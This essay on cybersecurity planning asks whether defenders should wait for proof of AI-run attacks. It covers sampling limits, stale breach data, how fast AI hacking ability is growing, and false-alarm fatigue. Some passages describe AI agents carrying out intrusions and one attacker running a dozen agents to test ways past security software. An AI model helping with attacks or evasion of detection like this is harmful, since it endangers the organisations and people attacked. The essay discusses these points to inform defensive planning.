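Infosecurity Magazine advised security teams to focus "only on proven threats". It said AI-run attacks would not become common soon, mainly because models made things up, so a human had to check their work, and because an AI company could end an attack by cutting off the attacker's access. Attackers could switch to freely available models, but those were less reliable.

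These observations were reasonable for 2025, but the "Yet" in the article's headline has held up better than the rest of it. Within about a year, agents were choosing many of their own steps in Taiwan, and the NCSC was reporting attackers who used cheap open models or bought access from illegal resellers.

People who investigate attacks know a great deal about the ones they have seen, and can easily assume that the next ones will be similar. *When the attacker is an AI agent*, from the security company Sophos, argues that it matters "surprisingly little" whether an intruder is a human or an AI. Its evidence is an AI agent's attack that existing detection systems caught because it was "loud". But quiet attacks are the ones that investigators are least likely to find. The same article describes an attacker who ran a dozen AI agents to test ways of getting past security software, so at least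 one person was already trying to make attacks harder to detect.

Even a large, representative sample can miss rare but important attacks. If an investigator examines 300 attacks and none uses a new method, the true share of attacks that do is probably below 1%. (If it were exactly 1%, the chance of seeing none would be only 5%.) This result is much more reassuring about the typical attack than about total harm, because 1% of attacks can cause most of the losses.

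The data are also old by the time anyone uses them. Verizon noted in May that the breaches in its latest report predated the most recent advances in AI. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking task AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that pace, a company that waits for proof and then needs a year to replace its old systems would by then face AI that can handle tasks nearly six times as long. Task length measures skill rather than harm, but such fast growth shows how quickly a sensible judgment about today's attacks can become a poor basis for planning.

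False alarms may make people less likely to heed later warnings, but the evidence is mixed. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed more Americans in areas with a higher share of false warnings. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths, presumably because people had learned to ignore the warnings. However, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found in 1998 that unnecessary hurricane evacuations had little effect on whether people in the Carolinas would leave the next time.

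Security staff get far more warnings than people in tornado country do. In 2013 a new detection system at the American retailer Target raised alerts about malicious software, but the staff did not act on them in time, and thieves took about 40 million card numbers. People could also fail to act on public warnings about AI. Those who remember that the feared wave of break-ins through PHP2Shell didn't happen may take longer to install the next emergency patch, even though quick patching may have prevented it.

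Sensible caution involves some false alarms. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a $50 million loss, and the warning has a 4% chance of being right. Acting on it prevents $2 million of losses on average, twice the cost, so the precaution is worthwhile even though 24 out of 25 such warnings will prove false. There is a 66% chance that the first ten warnings will all be false. A company that has paid for ten needless precautions in a row may well refuse the eleventh, unless whoever issued the warnings said from the start that each had only a 4% chance of being right.
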